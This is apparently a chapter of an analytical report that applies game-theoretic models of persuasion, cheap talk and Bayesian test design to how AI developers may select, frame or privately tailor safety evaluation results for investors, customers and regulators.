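Schwartzstein and Sunderam show why an independent critic who tells the truth may not solve the problem. In their example, an entrepreneur's first two companies failed and the next three succeeded. In truth, every company had the same chance of success, which implies a 57% chance for the next one. A persuader says that only the last three companies are relevant, which raises the forecast to 80%. The investor knows the true account but prefers the persuader's because it makes the record about five times as probable (8.3% against 1.7%). An investor willing to consider any explanation could be persuaded to forecast a 99% chance.

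The true account loses because it attributes much of the past to chance. A critic does better with an explanation that leads to the right forecast and fits the past closely. Against such a critic, the persuader can get the investor only to 76%. In the theory, this critic may use a false explanation to produce a true belief. An outside evaluator could hardly do that and stay credible, but an honest one can look for facts that explain the pattern. In the example of the 16 incidents, a critic who attributes the fall to luck is at a disadvantage of 8.1 to 1. If usage fell by two-thirds in the middle of the year and a critic can show it, the critic's explanation fits the counts as well as the developer's. The critic can then also warn that the incidents will return when usage does.

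Critics are less useful when they also want to push beliefs in one direction. If one persuader wants the investor to be optimistic, another wants the investor to be pessimistic, and the investor will consider any explanation, the forecast returns to 50%, where it was before the investor saw the record. This happens because each persuader's best defence is to explain the record as inevitable, and an inevitable record gives the investor no reason to change the original forecast. Similarly, if a developer and a campaigner can both explain away every incident, the public could end up ignoring figures it should take seriously.

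### Advisors, investors and an invented company

Barron and Fries (*Narrative Persuasion*, 2024) tested these ideas online, with 180 people playing advisors and 180 playing investors in each of their two main treatments. Each pair saw ten years of successes and failures at an invented company that had changed its chief executive once. The advisor proposed a date for the change and the company's chances of success before and after it. The investor then estimated the current chance of success, and a more accurate estimate raised the investor's expected earnings. A third of the advisors benefited from high estimates, a third from low ones and a third from accurate ones. Investors knew these proportions but not which kind of advisor they had.

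When advisors knew the true chances, those who wanted high estimates raised investors' estimates by 5.1 percentage points and those who wanted low estimates lowered them by 6.4, compared with advisors who wanted accuracy. When advisors knew no more than the investors, the effects were still 4.0 and 5.6 points. These effects are modest, but a fully strategic investor would have ignored the advice, because investors knew that their advisor had no extra information and probably had a reason to mislead them.

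In another treatment, investors chose between a human advisor's account and a computer's. They chose the human's 49% of the time even when the computer's was the true one. That figure doesn't measure how often deception succeeded, because a third of the human advisors wanted investors to be accurate. More usefully, in some rounds Barron and Fries kept the computer's forecast the same and varied only how well its supporting details fitted the data. Investors were 7.8 percentage points less likely to choose the human's account when those details fitted better. Advisors who wanted to mislead also made less biased claims when the competing account fitted better, although that estimate is less certain. Both results agree with the theory about rivals.

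Barron and Fries also tried three ways of protecting investors: telling them what their advisor stood to gain, asking them to interpret the data themselves first, and hiding the company's record from the advisor. None of these brought the average investor closer to the truth. Telling investors about the advisor's incentives made them more sceptical, but about 30% of the messages from biased advisors were truthful, and the investors seem to have discounted those too. Reminding readers of a safety report that the developer wants to look safe is therefore unlikely to be enough.

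### True reports that are hard to read

A developer can also leave readers to interpret the results themselves and make that laborious. In Jin and colleagues' experiment on complicated reports, senders could report a secret whole number from 1 to 10 either as a single number or as up to 20 numbers that the receiver had to add up. The incentives were the same as in the experiment on silence.

Over the rounds, senders came to report numbers of 8 or more simply and to split numbers of 3 or less into at least 15 parts. They also split numbers in between this way about a third of the time. Receivers guessed too high when the number was low or in the middle, and kept doing so even though both players learned the true number after every round. By contrast, repeated feedback largely stops people from trusting a sender's silence. Jin and colleagues suggest that receivers may have been naive about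 why senders chose complexity, or overconfident about their ability to deal with it.

A safety report can create the same sort of work by splitting one leak rate across twenty tables, each for a different file type and number of attempts. Every table may be accurate, but a reader who wants the overall rate has to weight and combine them, when the developer could do this once and report the result in a single line.

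Aghamolla and Smith (2022), in *Strategic complexity in disclosure*, observe that company managers use complexity to obscure bad news in some cases and to give investors more precise information in others. A bank's security team might want all twenty tables so that it can find the results for the only two file types it handles. Accounting researchers have studied whether companies obscure or inform by examining the tone and readability of their reports.

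### When an interpretation helps

Banning interpretation and printing only the figures would not solve the problem, because someone has to decide what counts as a successful attack before anyone can count 12 of them, and many readers would not know what to make of the number. Schwartzstein and Sunderam give the example of a patient who needs a doctor to explain a test result. Ispano (2023), in *The perils of a coherent narrative*, similarly finds that the persuader and the decision-maker can both gain under some conditions, for example when the persuader can privately learn the truth.

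An interpretation can also help and mislead at the same time. Schwartzstein and Sunderam's *Online Appendix* divides the effect on the receiver into an information component, which is the value of replacing the receiver's own interpretation with the true one, and a framing component, which is the further gain or loss from replacing the true one with the persuader's. Suppose a customer can't make sense of the incident counts and expects 8 incidents next quarter. The true rate is 4, and the developer persuades the customer to expect 2. If the customer's loss is the square of the error, the loss is 16 with its own forecast, 0 with the true one and 4 with the developer's. The information component is a gain of 16 and the framing component a loss of 4, so the customer is better off than with no explanation but worse off than with an honest one. A developer therefore can't defend a slanted explanation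 just by showing that its readers knew less before.

Outsiders can rarely do this calculation, because they don't know the true interpretation, but they can ask how the developer would have explained the opposite result. If the incidents had gone 2, 2, 6, 6, the developer might have said that its safeguards had failed, or that the numbers were too small to mean anything. If it would have said the numbers were too small, it should not credit its safeguards with the decrease that actually occurred.

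It also matters whether the report contains the information a reader would need to reach a different conclusion. For the incidents, that includes usage figures and any changes in the definition. For the attacks, it includes both counts, the number of attempts and the number of techniques they covered. A developer that believes its own explanation can add a forecast for the next quarter, when the results might prove the explanation wrong.

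The earlier test for differences between reports also applies to wording. If a customer bought the model after reading "down 60%" but would have refused after reading the regulator's version, "1.2% succeed", the difference in wording was misleading. Some readers may react differently to the two phrases even when they have all the numbers. In that case neither phrase is neutral, but the developer can print both side by side, which takes one extra line.

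## Unverifiable claims heard by two audiences at once

When a developer selects or interprets its results, the figures it publishes are still true, but much of what it says about safety is unverifiable cheap talk, such as its opinion of how capable its next model will be. A single audience may have no reason to believe such a statement, but two audiences who hear it together may, because an exaggeration that helps the developer with one can hurt it with the other.

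### Gains from telling the truth

*Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) analyses the simplest case, with one sender and two receivers. Only the sender knows which of two states is true. Each receiver picks one of two actions and wants it to match the state. The sender's payoff is the sum of what he gets from each receiver's action.

Suppose a developer's new model is either powerful (state 1) or modest (state 2). The developer wants investors to believe the model is powerful, so that they invest, and a regulator to believe it is modest, so that the regulator requires few safeguards. Let v1 be what the developer gains by telling investors the truth about a powerful model, compared with telling them a lie they would believe. Let v2 be the same gain when the model is modest, and let w1 and w2 be the corresponding gains with the regulator. A negative value means that the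 developer does better by lying to that audience.

Suppose investors believe whatever the developer tells them in private. The developer then gains v1 by telling the truth rather than lying in state 1, and v2 in state 2. If either number is negative, it would lie in that state, so investors can take its word only if both are at least zero. The regulator can believe a private claim under the same condition on w1 and w2. A public statement reaches both audiences, so the truth gains the developer v1 + w1 in state 1 and v2 + w2 in state 2, and the claim is credible if neither sum is negative. A developer with reason to be honest with each audience in private therefore also has reason to be honest with both in public. The converse is false, because a gain with one audience can outweigh a smaller loss with the other.

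Suppose a developer gains 1 by exaggerating a modest model to investors, and 1 by playing down a powerful model to the regulator. Neither audience should then believe what it says in private. In public, a developer that calls a modest model powerful still gains 1 from investors, but loses 3 because the regulator requires extra safeguards. One that calls a powerful model modest gains 1 with the regulator but loses 3 in investment. The developer therefore tells the truth in public, whether its model is powerful or modest. Farrell and Gibbons call this *mutual discipline*.

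Mutual discipline requires the developer's stakes to depend on how powerful its model really is. Wanting the two audiences to believe opposite things isn't enough. Suppose that looking powerful to investors is worth a in both states, and looking modest to the regulator is worth b in both. Then v = (a, −a) and w = (−b, b), and the sums are a − b and b − a. One sum is negative unless a = b, so the developer will always say whatever pleases the audience that matters more to it. The stakes might differ between states because a developer with a powerful model can make better use of the investors' money, while one with a modest model earns too little to pay for strict safeguards.

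Adding an audience can also destroy credibility, which Farrell and Gibbons call *subversion*. Suppose now that the model has a serious flaw in state 1 and none in state 2. The developer wants an outside evaluator to know the truth either way, because the evaluator can help fix a real flaw and a false alarm would waste everyone's time. That gives v = (1, 1). Admitting a flaw to customers lowers the developer's payoff by 3, while truthfully reassuring them raises it by 1, so w = (−3, 1). The evaluator can believe what the developer says in private. In public, admitting a flaw would lower the developer's payoff by 2 overall, so it would deny the flaw, and the evaluator would learn nothing from the denial. Farrell and Gibbons give the example of a letter of recommendation, whose writer may be less honest if the candidate will read it. The same reasoning supports Charnock and colleagues' suggestion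 that confidential reviews make developers more open.

If admitting the flaw to customers lowered the developer's payoff by only 0.5, the developer would be honest in public, and customers would learn something they could not have learned in private. The table lists this case as *one-sided discipline*, along with the other four possibilities.

| Case | v | w | Sums | Credible in private to | Credible in public |
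|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full communication | (1, 1) | (2, 1) | (3, 2) | Both | Yes |
| One-sided discipline | (1, 1) | (−0.5, 1) | (0.5, 2) | One | Yes |
| Mutual discipline | (3, −1) | (−1, 3) | (2, 2) | Neither | Yes |
| Subversion | (1, 1) | (−3, 1) | (−2, 2) | One | No |
| No communication | (3, −1) | (1, −3) | (4, −4) | Neither | No |

### Why the developer may prefer to say nothing

These conditions show when audiences could believe an honest public claim, but they do not guarantee that the developer will make one. If both audiences ignore everything the developer says, it has no reason to match its claims to the truth, so the audiences are right to ignore them. This outcome, *pooling*, is an equilibrium for any values of v and w, whether the claims are private or public.

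Farrell and Gibbons argue that pooling is sometimes implausible. In the mutual discipline case, suppose both audiences would treat the model as modest if they had no information. A developer with a powerful model gets 0 if the audiences ignore its announcement and 2 if they believe it. The developer can announce that the model is powerful and point out that it would have no reason to say so if the model were modest. Audiences who know the payoffs can confirm this, so they should believe the announcement.

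But the two audiences may need different amounts of convincing. Suppose both think there is a 50% chance that the model is powerful. Investors put in money if they think the chance is above 30%, and the regulator demands strict safeguards only if it is above 70% in its view. With no further information, the investors invest and the regulator holds off. The developer then gets 3 whether or not the model is powerful, compared with 2 from telling the truth, so it would rather say nothing.

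Farrell and Gibbons compare this to a boss who knows which of two employees will get a promotion and wants both to stay. The boss keeps quiet, and both stay because each still hopes to be promoted. Farrell and Gibbons expect a sender in this position to avoid speaking in public, though he may still make meaningless statements in private. A rule that forced the developer to speak publicly would not solve this by itself, because the developer could comply with a vague statement.

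### Partly informative claims

With only two states, a developer that sticks to one message per state can reveal everything or nothing. *How to talk to multiple audiences* (Goltsman and Pavlov, 2011) allows for claims in between. In its main examples, the truth, θ, is a number from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely. In the AI case, θ could measure how dangerous a model is, and each audience could choose how many precautions to take on the same scale. The developer wants both audiences to choose θ. An audience with bias b wants θ + b, so an audience with a positive bias is more cautious than the developer would like. The developer's loss is the sum of the squared gaps between θ and each audience's choice.

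Suppose the developer publicly overstates the danger by d, and both audiences believe it. They choose θ + d + b1 and θ + d + b2, so its loss is

(d + b1)² + (d + b2)² = 2(d + b̄)² + (b1 − b2)²/2

where b̄ is the average of the two biases. Nothing the developer says can change the last term, so it behaves as though it were talking to a single listener with the average bias.

The listener's bias limits how much the developer can credibly tell them. Suppose the developer reports only "low" or "high", depending on whether the true value is below or above a cut-off x on a scale from 0 to 1. A listener with a positive bias b responds to "low" with x/2 + b and to "high" with (1 + x)/2 + b. The developer must be indifferent between the two responses at the cut-off, so x = 1/2 + 2b. With a bias of 1/8, "low" covers three-quarters of the scale. With a bias of 1/4 or more, it covers the whole scale,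 so the developer can't credibly say anything.

If a business customer has a bias of 0 and a regulator has a bias of 1/2, the developer can tell the customer the exact truth in private but can tell the regulator nothing. In public the average bias is 1/4, so neither learns anything, which is another case of subversion. The result is different if the customer is reckless and has a bias of −1/2. In private, the developer would exaggerate the danger to this customer and play it down to the regulator, so neither would believe it. In public the average bias is 0, and the developer's loss from misstating the danger by d is 2d² + 1/2. This loss is smallest when d is 0, so both audiences learn the exact truth.

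Goltsman and Pavlov conclude that senders prefer private messages when the average bias is large, and public ones when it is small and the audiences are far apart. When the audiences are more alike, either can be better. If the customer has no bias and the regulator's is 0.45, a public claim is credible but nearly useless, because "low" covers 95% of the scale. The developer prefers to speak privately unless the regulator's bias is below about 0.29. The regulator prefers the public claim, because it learns nothing from a private one when its bias is at least 1/4.

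They also show that mixing public and private messages can work better than either alone. When the bias is 0 for the customer and 1/4 for the regulator, the developer can announce publicly whether the danger is above or below about 0.73. If the danger is above that level, the developer also tells the customer the exact figure in private. Otherwise, it tells the customer nothing more, even though the two want the same thing. This makes the announcement more credible, because a developer that falsely says "low" to calm the regulator must also leave its customer with only a rough idea of the danger.

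| Messages | Developer's expected loss | Customer's | Regulator's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private only | 0.146 | 0 | 0.083 |
| Public only | 0.135 | 0.036 | 0.036 |
| Mixed | 0.129 | 0.033 | 0.034 |

The regulator does best under the mixed arrangement, but the customer is better off when the developer speaks only in private. So briefing one audience privately doesn't necessarily leave the other worse off.

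All of this applies to claims that nobody can check. Goltsman and Pavlov note that if the sender can prove its statements, in some cases each audience would learn something from a private message but neither would learn anything from a public one.

### Investors and competitors

Accounting researchers took up the problem early because a listed company's investors and competitors read the same announcements. *Disclosure Policies with Multiple Users* (Newman and Sansing, 1993) models a company whose shareholder wants to know its true value in order to plan spending. The company would like to tell the shareholder, but a potential competitor will hear too, and will enter the market if it looks profitable.

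Rahman (2012) explains in *A Review of Firms' Voluntary Disclosure Decisions* that a company has no reason to lie about its value if entry is so cheap that a competitor will come anyway, or so expensive that it never will. Between these extremes, a company that would lose a lot from entry can credibly give only a range for its value. Everyone knows it wants to keep the competitor out, so nobody would believe an exact number.

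Gigler (1994), in *Self-Enforcing Voluntary Disclosures*, studies a company that wants to mislead both audiences. It is selling shares, so it wants investors to think demand for its product is high, but it wants an existing competitor to think demand is low and produce less. It can't credibly tell either of them anything in private.

Raghunandan (2015), in *Self-Enforcing Voluntary Disclosures (Gigler ’94)*, sets out the equations, and a version with two levels of demand shows how they work. Let demand t be 12 or 9, and let the price be t minus the two companies' total output. If both audiences believe the company's claim that demand is m, the competitor produces m/3 and investors expect a profit of m²/9. They supply an amount K in return for a share of the company that they think is worth K. The existing owners are left with

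(1 − 9K/m²) × (t − m/3)²/4

| Amount raised (K) | Demand is 12: say 12 | Demand is 12: say 9 | Demand is 9: say 9 | Demand is 9: say 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14 | 15.75 | 7 | 5.47 |
| 4 | 12 | 11.25 | 5 | 4.69 |
| 5 | 11 | 9 | 4 | 4.30 |

When the company raises 2, it cares mostly about its competitor, so it would hide high demand. When it raises 5, it cares mostly about investors and would exaggerate low demand. It is honest in both states only if it raises between 3.4 and about 4.5. In Gigler's full model, where demand varies continuously, public claims are also informative only if the company raises neither too little nor too much, and even then it can credibly give only a range for demand.

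This reverses competitors' role under verifiable disclosure, where fear of them led companies to withhold results. Here, investors can believe a company's claims only because competitors hear them too. Similarly, the credibility of an AI company's claims about demand for its models could depend on how much money it is raising, even if its honesty and evidence stay the same.

### Whether people behave this way

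Battaglini and Makarov tested all five of Farrell and Gibbons's cases on 48 Princeton students in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences* (2010). In each round a computer tossed a coin and showed the result only to a sender, who reported heads or tails, truthfully or not. Receivers then chose between two actions. The students played 18 rounds in pairs, then 20 in groups of three, where both receivers saw the same message. Partners and roles changed at random every round, and everyone could see the payoffs.

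In the mutual discipline game, for example, the sender could gain 10 points with one receiver by lying about heads, but would lose 20 with the other. Lying about tails had the same effect with the receivers reversed. The paired figures in the table are for the two receivers. In theory, senders should tell the truth 100% of the time where honesty is credible and 50% of the time where it isn't, since a message that is right half the time gives no information about a coin toss.

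| Case | Sender truthful in private | Sender truthful in public | Receivers believed in private | Receivers believed in public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full communication | 97%, 96% | 100% | 97%, 97% | 98%, 97% |
| One-sided discipline | 96%, 72% | 92% | 97%, 56% | 97%, 17% |
| Mutual discipline | 43%, 63% | 94% | 81%, 85% | 95%, 92% |
| Subversion | 97%, 72% | 80% | 97%, 56% | 22%, 69% |
| No communication | 72%, 63% | 56% | 56%, 57% | 55%, 70% |

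In all ten comparisons between a private game and its public version, senders responded to the extra audience in the direction the theory predicts. Mutual discipline had the most striking effect, raising truthfulness from about 50% to 94%. Subversion was weaker than predicted, as senders still told the truth 80% of the time.

Receivers did worse than senders. Under subversion, the receiver who had good reason to trust the sender in private believed only 22% of public messages, although believing all of them would have been right 80% of the time. Under one-sided discipline, the receiver whose interests conflicted with the sender's believed only 17%, although 92% were true. Battaglini and Makarov suggest that this receiver considered their own conflict with the sender and ignored the other audience. A regulator could make the same mistake by dismissing a claim as self-serving when the developer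 has made it to investors and regulators together. The students made fewer mistakes with practice and improved fastest in the games they found hardest.

Other experiments are less encouraging. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Drugov, Hernán-González and colleagues) also found that communicating publicly makes senders more truthful, but much less than the theory predicts. In Li and Peeters's experiment in *Cheap talk with multiple strategically interacting audiences*, a company had reason to understate demand to two possible competitors. Its messages still contained some truth, which the competitors picked up, but their decisions about entering the market were no more efficient than without communication.

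### What the models leave out

Receivers in the laboratory could see the sender's payoffs on a screen, but a regulator has to guess how much a developer would gain by impressing investors and whether that gain depends on the truth. In the mutual discipline example, if the developer gained 0.5 instead of 3 from truthfully calling a powerful model powerful, the sum in that state would be −0.5. The developer's public claims would then no longer be credible, even though the regulator would hear the same words.

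Farrell and Gibbons also leave out reputation. In *Credibility of Voluntary Disclosure*, Stocken (2000) studies a manager who makes unverifiable claims to an investor. If they meet only once, the manager can't communicate anything. If they meet repeatedly, the manager is almost always truthful, provided he is patient, later accounting reports are good enough to show whether he told the truth, and the investor judges him over a long enough period.

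Penalties can also help, but not reliably. *Disclosure-Disciplining Mechanisms* combines the effects of investors and competitors with the threat of shareholder lawsuits, and finds that the lawsuits make voluntary disclosures more credible only under certain circumstances. In these models, a developer chooses its words after learning the truth. It would have more options if it could commit in advance to a rule for its private reports.

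Reputation does more to keep developers honest about some safety claims than others. If a developer predicts two security incidents next quarter and has six, its audiences will soon know the prediction was wrong. If it says its models have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year when the true figure is 2%, the chance of ten years without a catastrophe is still 82%, compared with 99% if the claim were true. A decade without a catastrophe would therefore do little to show whether the developer had been honest.

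## Choosing tests and reporting rules in advance, for one audience or several

A developer can influence its audiences before it has any results, by choosing which tests to run and how it will report them. Ezell and Bucknall, in *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, warn that AI firms may have incentives to keep information about risks from being produced, as well as to conceal or distort it. Alonso and Câmara (2016), in *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, give the similar example of a pharmaceutical company deciding which animal tests to perform first. This influence works even on audiences who know exactly what the company is doing, as long as the company can commit to its plan.

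### A test that fails only some unsafe models

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) sets out the standard model. The sender first chooses a test, which fixes how likely each result is if a claim is true and if it is false. The receiver sees this choice. The sender can't hide or alter the result, and the receiver uses it to update their belief in the claim by Bayes' rule, then acts.

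Suppose everyone thinks there is a 40% chance that a new AI model is safe. Business customers will buy it if they think the chance is at least 50%. A regulator will let hospitals use the model if it thinks the chance is at least 80%. The customers are not hospitals, so they can buy the model whatever the regulator decides.

If customers are the only audience, they refuse to buy without a test. With a perfect test, 40 out of 100 such models would pass, and customers would buy those. But the developer can sell more often with a weak test, perhaps one that tries only crude attacks, which all 40 safe models pass along with 40 of the 60 unsafe ones. Half of the 80 models that pass are safe, so a pass raises customers' confidence that a model is safe to exactly 50%, and they buy. The developer therefore makes the sale 80% of the time.

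No test can do better, because the posteriors must average to the prior. Here, 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.4. If customers bought more than 80% of the time, always with a belief of at least 50%, their average belief would exceed 40%. In general, the highest possible chance of approval is the prior divided by the audience's threshold. For the regulator this is 0.4/0.8, or 50%. The test that achieves it passes the 40 safe models and only 10 unsafe ones.

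In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, a judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts when the probability of guilt is at least 50%. A prosecutor who designs the investigation well gets convictions 60% of the time.

The customers judge the test correctly. They know that it is weak, and half of the models that pass are safe, but the test doesn't reduce their average loss. In the measure of loss that Fréchette and colleagues use, these customers lose 0.5 by buying an unsafe model and 0.5 by refusing a safe one. If they refuse every model, they turn away 40 safe ones in 100, and their average loss is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. If they follow the test, they buy 40 unsafe ones in 100, and their average loss is again 0.2. The regulator's expected loss is also the same with or without its test, at 0.08, so the developer gets the whole benefit of testing.

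A stricter audience gets a more informative test. If the regulator could credibly insist on 95% confidence that a model is safe, the developer's best test would pass only about 2 unsafe models along with the 40 safe ones. Kamenica and Gentzkow also find that a sender may reveal less when its preferences are more closely aligned with the receiver's. An audience that already approves may get no test. Customers who started out 60% confident that the model was safe would buy it anyway, so a developer that cared only about selling to them could gain nothing by testing.

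The developer also has to know its audience's threshold. If customers actually need to be 52% confident that the product is safe, a test designed to bring them to 50% will lead to no sales. A cautious developer might aim for 55% and accept a 73% chance of a sale.

### One report for both audiences

Now suppose that the customers and the regulator read the same report, and that each approval is worth 1 to the developer. The developer's payoff, graphed against the audiences' belief that the model is safe, is 0 below 0.5, steps up to 1 at 0.5, and steps up to 2 at 0.8.

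A test with two possible results splits the prior of 0.4 into two posteriors, one higher and one lower. The developer's expected payoff is the average of the payoffs at those posteriors, weighted by how likely each result is. On the graph, this average is the height, at the prior, of the straight line joining the two points. The best line follows the path of a string stretched tightly over the top of the steps. Mathematicians call this path the *concave closure* of the payoff, and its height at the prior is the highest expected payoff the developer can get.

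Here the string rises in a straight line from a payoff of 0 at a belief of 0 to a payoff of 2 at a belief of 0.8, then stays level. At a belief of 0.4, its height is 1.0. The string touches the steps at beliefs of 0 and 0.8, so the best public test is the one designed for the regulator. With that test, both audiences approve half the time, and neither approves otherwise. The customers' weaker test would yield only 0.8, because it never satisfies the regulator. A perfect test would also yield 0.8, since both audiences would approve 40% of the time.

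### A separate report for each

With private reports, the developer can use the weak test for the customers and the strict one for the regulator. The customers approve 80% of the time and the regulator 50%, for an average of 1.3 approvals. The additional 0.3 comes entirely from customers buying unsafe models that the regulator's test would have caught.

The total is 1.3 regardless of how many unsafe models both tests miss, but that overlap matters if the developer has some other goal. The customers' test might miss every unsafe model that the regulator's misses, and 30 others. Or the two tests might miss different models. For example, the customers' test could miss models that leak files only after many attempts, while the regulator's could miss models that leak them when the attacker writes in an unusual language.

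| Out of 100 models | Same blind spots | Different blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| Safe, both approve | 40 | 40 |
| Unsafe, both approve | 10 | 0 |
| Unsafe, only customers approve | 30 | 40 |
| Unsafe, only the regulator approves | 0 | 10 |
| Unsafe, neither approves | 20 | 10 |
| **Both approve** | **50** | **40** |
| **At least one approves** | **80** | **90** |

If the developer needs both approvals, it wants the same blind spots and succeeds 50% of the time. It can't do better, because the regulator never approves more often than that. A public report achieves the same rate, so private channels give this developer no advantage.

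If either approval is enough, the developer does best when the regulator and the customers mistakenly approve different unsafe models. Both audiences approve the 40 safe models anyway. If the customers also approve 40 unsafe models and the regulator approves another 10, the developer has a 90% chance of success. With a public report, anything that convinces the regulator also convinces the customers, so the developer can only aim at the customers' threshold and succeed 80% of the time.

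*Private Bayesian persuasion* (Arieli and Babichenko, 2019) generalises the first of these cases. When each extra approval is worth more than the last, the best private plan makes the good messages coincide as much as possible. When each is worth less, the best plan tends to keep them apart. *Algorithmic Information Structure Design* (Dughmi, 2017) illustrates the latter with an academic adviser whose student has applied for two fellowships and needs only one. The student has a one-in-three chance of being excellent, and each programme makes an award if it thinks the chance is at least 50%. A public letter can win an award two-thirds of the time. Private letters always win one, because the adviser recommends an excellent student to both programmes and a weak student to one of them, chosen at random. Private channels can therefore help a sender even when its audiences are identical.

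Bergemann and Morris (2016), in *Information Design, Bayesian Persuasion, and Bayes Correlated Equilibrium*, state the rule in terms of actions. A sender prefers public signals when it wants the receivers to act alike and private signals when it wants them to act differently. Private reports can also have a much larger advantage than the 1.3 against 1.0 in the example. Dughmi and Xu (2016), in *Algorithmic Persuasion with No Externalities*, show that the advantage can grow polynomially, even though no receiver cares what the others do.

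Every audience in these examples draws the right conclusion from what it sees, but the customers' report still fails the earlier test for a suspect difference between reports. Under the plan with the same blind spots, in 30 cases out of 100 the customers buy a model they would have refused if they had seen the regulator's result.

Customers can protect themselves by collecting their own evidence. Suppose they run a check that gives the right answer 80% of the time. It clears 32 of the 40 safe models and 12 of the 60 unsafe ones. Of those 44 models, 73% are safe, so the customers buy them without further persuasion. The check rejects the other 8 safe models and 48 unsafe ones. Even if the developer knows the result of the check and adjusts its report, it can sell only 16 of these, 8 of them unsafe. Its total sales fall from 80 to 60, and the number of unsafe models sold falls from 40 to 20.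 Bergemann and Morris prove more generally that a sender has fewer outcomes to choose from when receivers are better informed.

### When one audience sees another's report

Private reports sometimes leak. Suppose the two tests have the same blind spots and the customers see the regulator's report. In the 30 cases where the customers' test passed the model but the regulator's test failed it, the customers now know the model is unsafe and refuse it. The developer's expected approvals drop from 1.3 to 1.0, the same number it could have had from a public report.

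Leaking the customers' report to the regulator changes nothing. Any model that passes the regulator's test also passes the customers' test, so the regulator learns nothing new. A leak hurts the developer when it goes from the stricter audience to the more lenient one. This can happen even if the regulator doesn't release the report, because customers can infer the result if the regulator announces which models it has permitted.

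A developer that expects its audiences to share reports can redesign its tests. The table gives the most it can achieve under each arrangement.

| Who sees what | Average number of approvals | Chance of both | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each audience sees only its own report | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| The regulator also sees the customers' report | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| The customers also see the regulator's report | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
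| Everyone sees both | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

A regulator that reads everything the developer tells its customers can stop the developer from exploiting different blind spots, but this doesn't stop customers from buying models that failed the regulator's test. Showing customers the regulator's report prevents both problems.

Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues (2022) prove in *Multi-Channel Bayesian Persuasion* that a sender is restricted only when one receiver sees every channel that another sees. Suppose there are three channels and three audiences, and each audience sees a different pair of channels. The sender can split a message into two halves, each of which looks random alone, and send them through the two channels that only one audience can combine. Only that audience can read the message, even though each channel has two readers. A developer writing in plain English could hardly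 go that far, but it could get part of the effect by putting a claim in one document and the definition needed to understand it in another.

The advantage of private reports can disappear quickly as more messages leak. In *Leakage-Robust Bayesian Persuasion*, Haghtalab, Qiao and Yang (2024) consider the best private plan when approvals reinforce one another. They show that a single leak can defeat this plan whenever some audiences are harder to persuade than others. The plan sends every audience a good message if the claim is true, so one leaked bad message proves the claim false. The sender can guard against this by sometimes sending bad messages even when the claim is true. A leaked bad message then no longer proves the claim false, but the sender gives up some approvals.

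The size of this sacrifice depends on the number of leaked messages, k, that each audience might see. If the sender wants a plan that survives any pattern of leaks, private persuasion without leaks can be better by a factor that grows like 2ᵏ, up to the number of audiences. This worst case arises when approvals reinforce one another. With 1,000 audiences, about ten leaks per audience can then wipe out the advantage over a public report, since 2¹⁰ is about 1,000. When approvals substitute for one another, the factor grows only in proportion to k. Both factors are worst cases, and random leaks usually do less damage. If a single randomly chosen audience receives all the leaked messages, the sender's loss stays within a constant factor however many messages leak.

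The risk of a leak can also make the developer prefer a public report from the start. The plan with different blind spots succeeds 90% of the time if nothing leaks. If both audiences see both reports, each refuses whenever either test has failed, and the plan succeeds 40% of the time. If the probability of a leak is ℓ, the plan's chance of success is 0.9 − 0.5ℓ. A public report succeeds 80% of the time, so it is better when ℓ is above 0.2.

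### Whether a developer can commit

These results rely on the developer following its announced plan. Kamenica and Gentzkow defend this assumption with several examples. American prosecutors must by law disclose evidence that favours the accused. Schools stick to published grading policies. Major medical journals require researchers to register a clinical trial before enrolling patients, and AI developers could copy this form of commitment.

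They also show that the developer doesn't have to promise to publish the result. Under verifiable disclosure, unravelling produces the same outcomes as full commitment, provided the audience knows which test the developer ran and how often.

Suppose each run of the customers' test catches an unsafe model one time in three, independently of earlier runs. A developer that secretly reruns the test once after a failure gets about 53 of the 60 unsafe models through, instead of 40. If customers trust the published plan, they still buy after a pass, so sales rise to 93% of models, but only 43% of the models sold are safe. If customers suspect a rerun, they buy nothing.

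A rerun does no harm if customers expect it. If they know there will be two attempts, the developer can toughen the test so that 42% of unsafe models pass each time, and their overall pass rate is again two-thirds. A developer facing wary customers would therefore like to give up its freedom to rerun tests secretly, although it will be tempted to do so once a test has failed.

If customers update correctly, the developer can achieve at most 80%, whether or not it can commit. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other form of communication gives the sender a larger gain. The developer can reach 93% only because customers are wrong about how it tests.

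Reputation might substitute for a binding promise, just as it can make cheap talk credible. Dughmi suggests that senders could also publish the code that generates their messages, so that outsiders can check it with audits or statistical tests. But for AI models, statistical tests alone would be slow to reveal dishonesty. In the example, an honest developer passes its test 80% of the time, and one that secretly reruns the test passes 93%. After ten releases, the honest developer has an 11% chance of a perfect record and the dishonest one a 50% chance. Ten passes in a row would be grounds for suspicion but not proof. An auditor who could read the test logs might find the reruns after one release.

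AI developers have a discouraging record on benchmarks. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying of Llama 4 that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks. It also reports that OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, and then used it to advertise its o3 model. OpenAI and the benchmark's makers kept their partnership secret until o3's release, and had only a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems. When the scores came out, readers could not check whether the same model had produced all of Llama 4's results or whether OpenAI had kept its agreement. Both cases concern capability rather than safety, but a developer could break a commitment about a safety test in the same ways.

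Developers' safety policies leave similar gaps. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored Anthropic's policy, as it stood in 2025, at 90% for its commitment to share evaluation results with relevant groups. The policy scored only 50% on replication because it did not require third parties to repeat the tests.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a compromise for outside assessors who work inside a developer. The contract could let the developer block publication of the assessors' findings but still require it to disclose the assessment's purpose and dates. Missing findings would then be a bad sign but not a conclusive one, because readers wouldn't know exactly which tests the assessors ran or whether the developer was protecting a trade secret.

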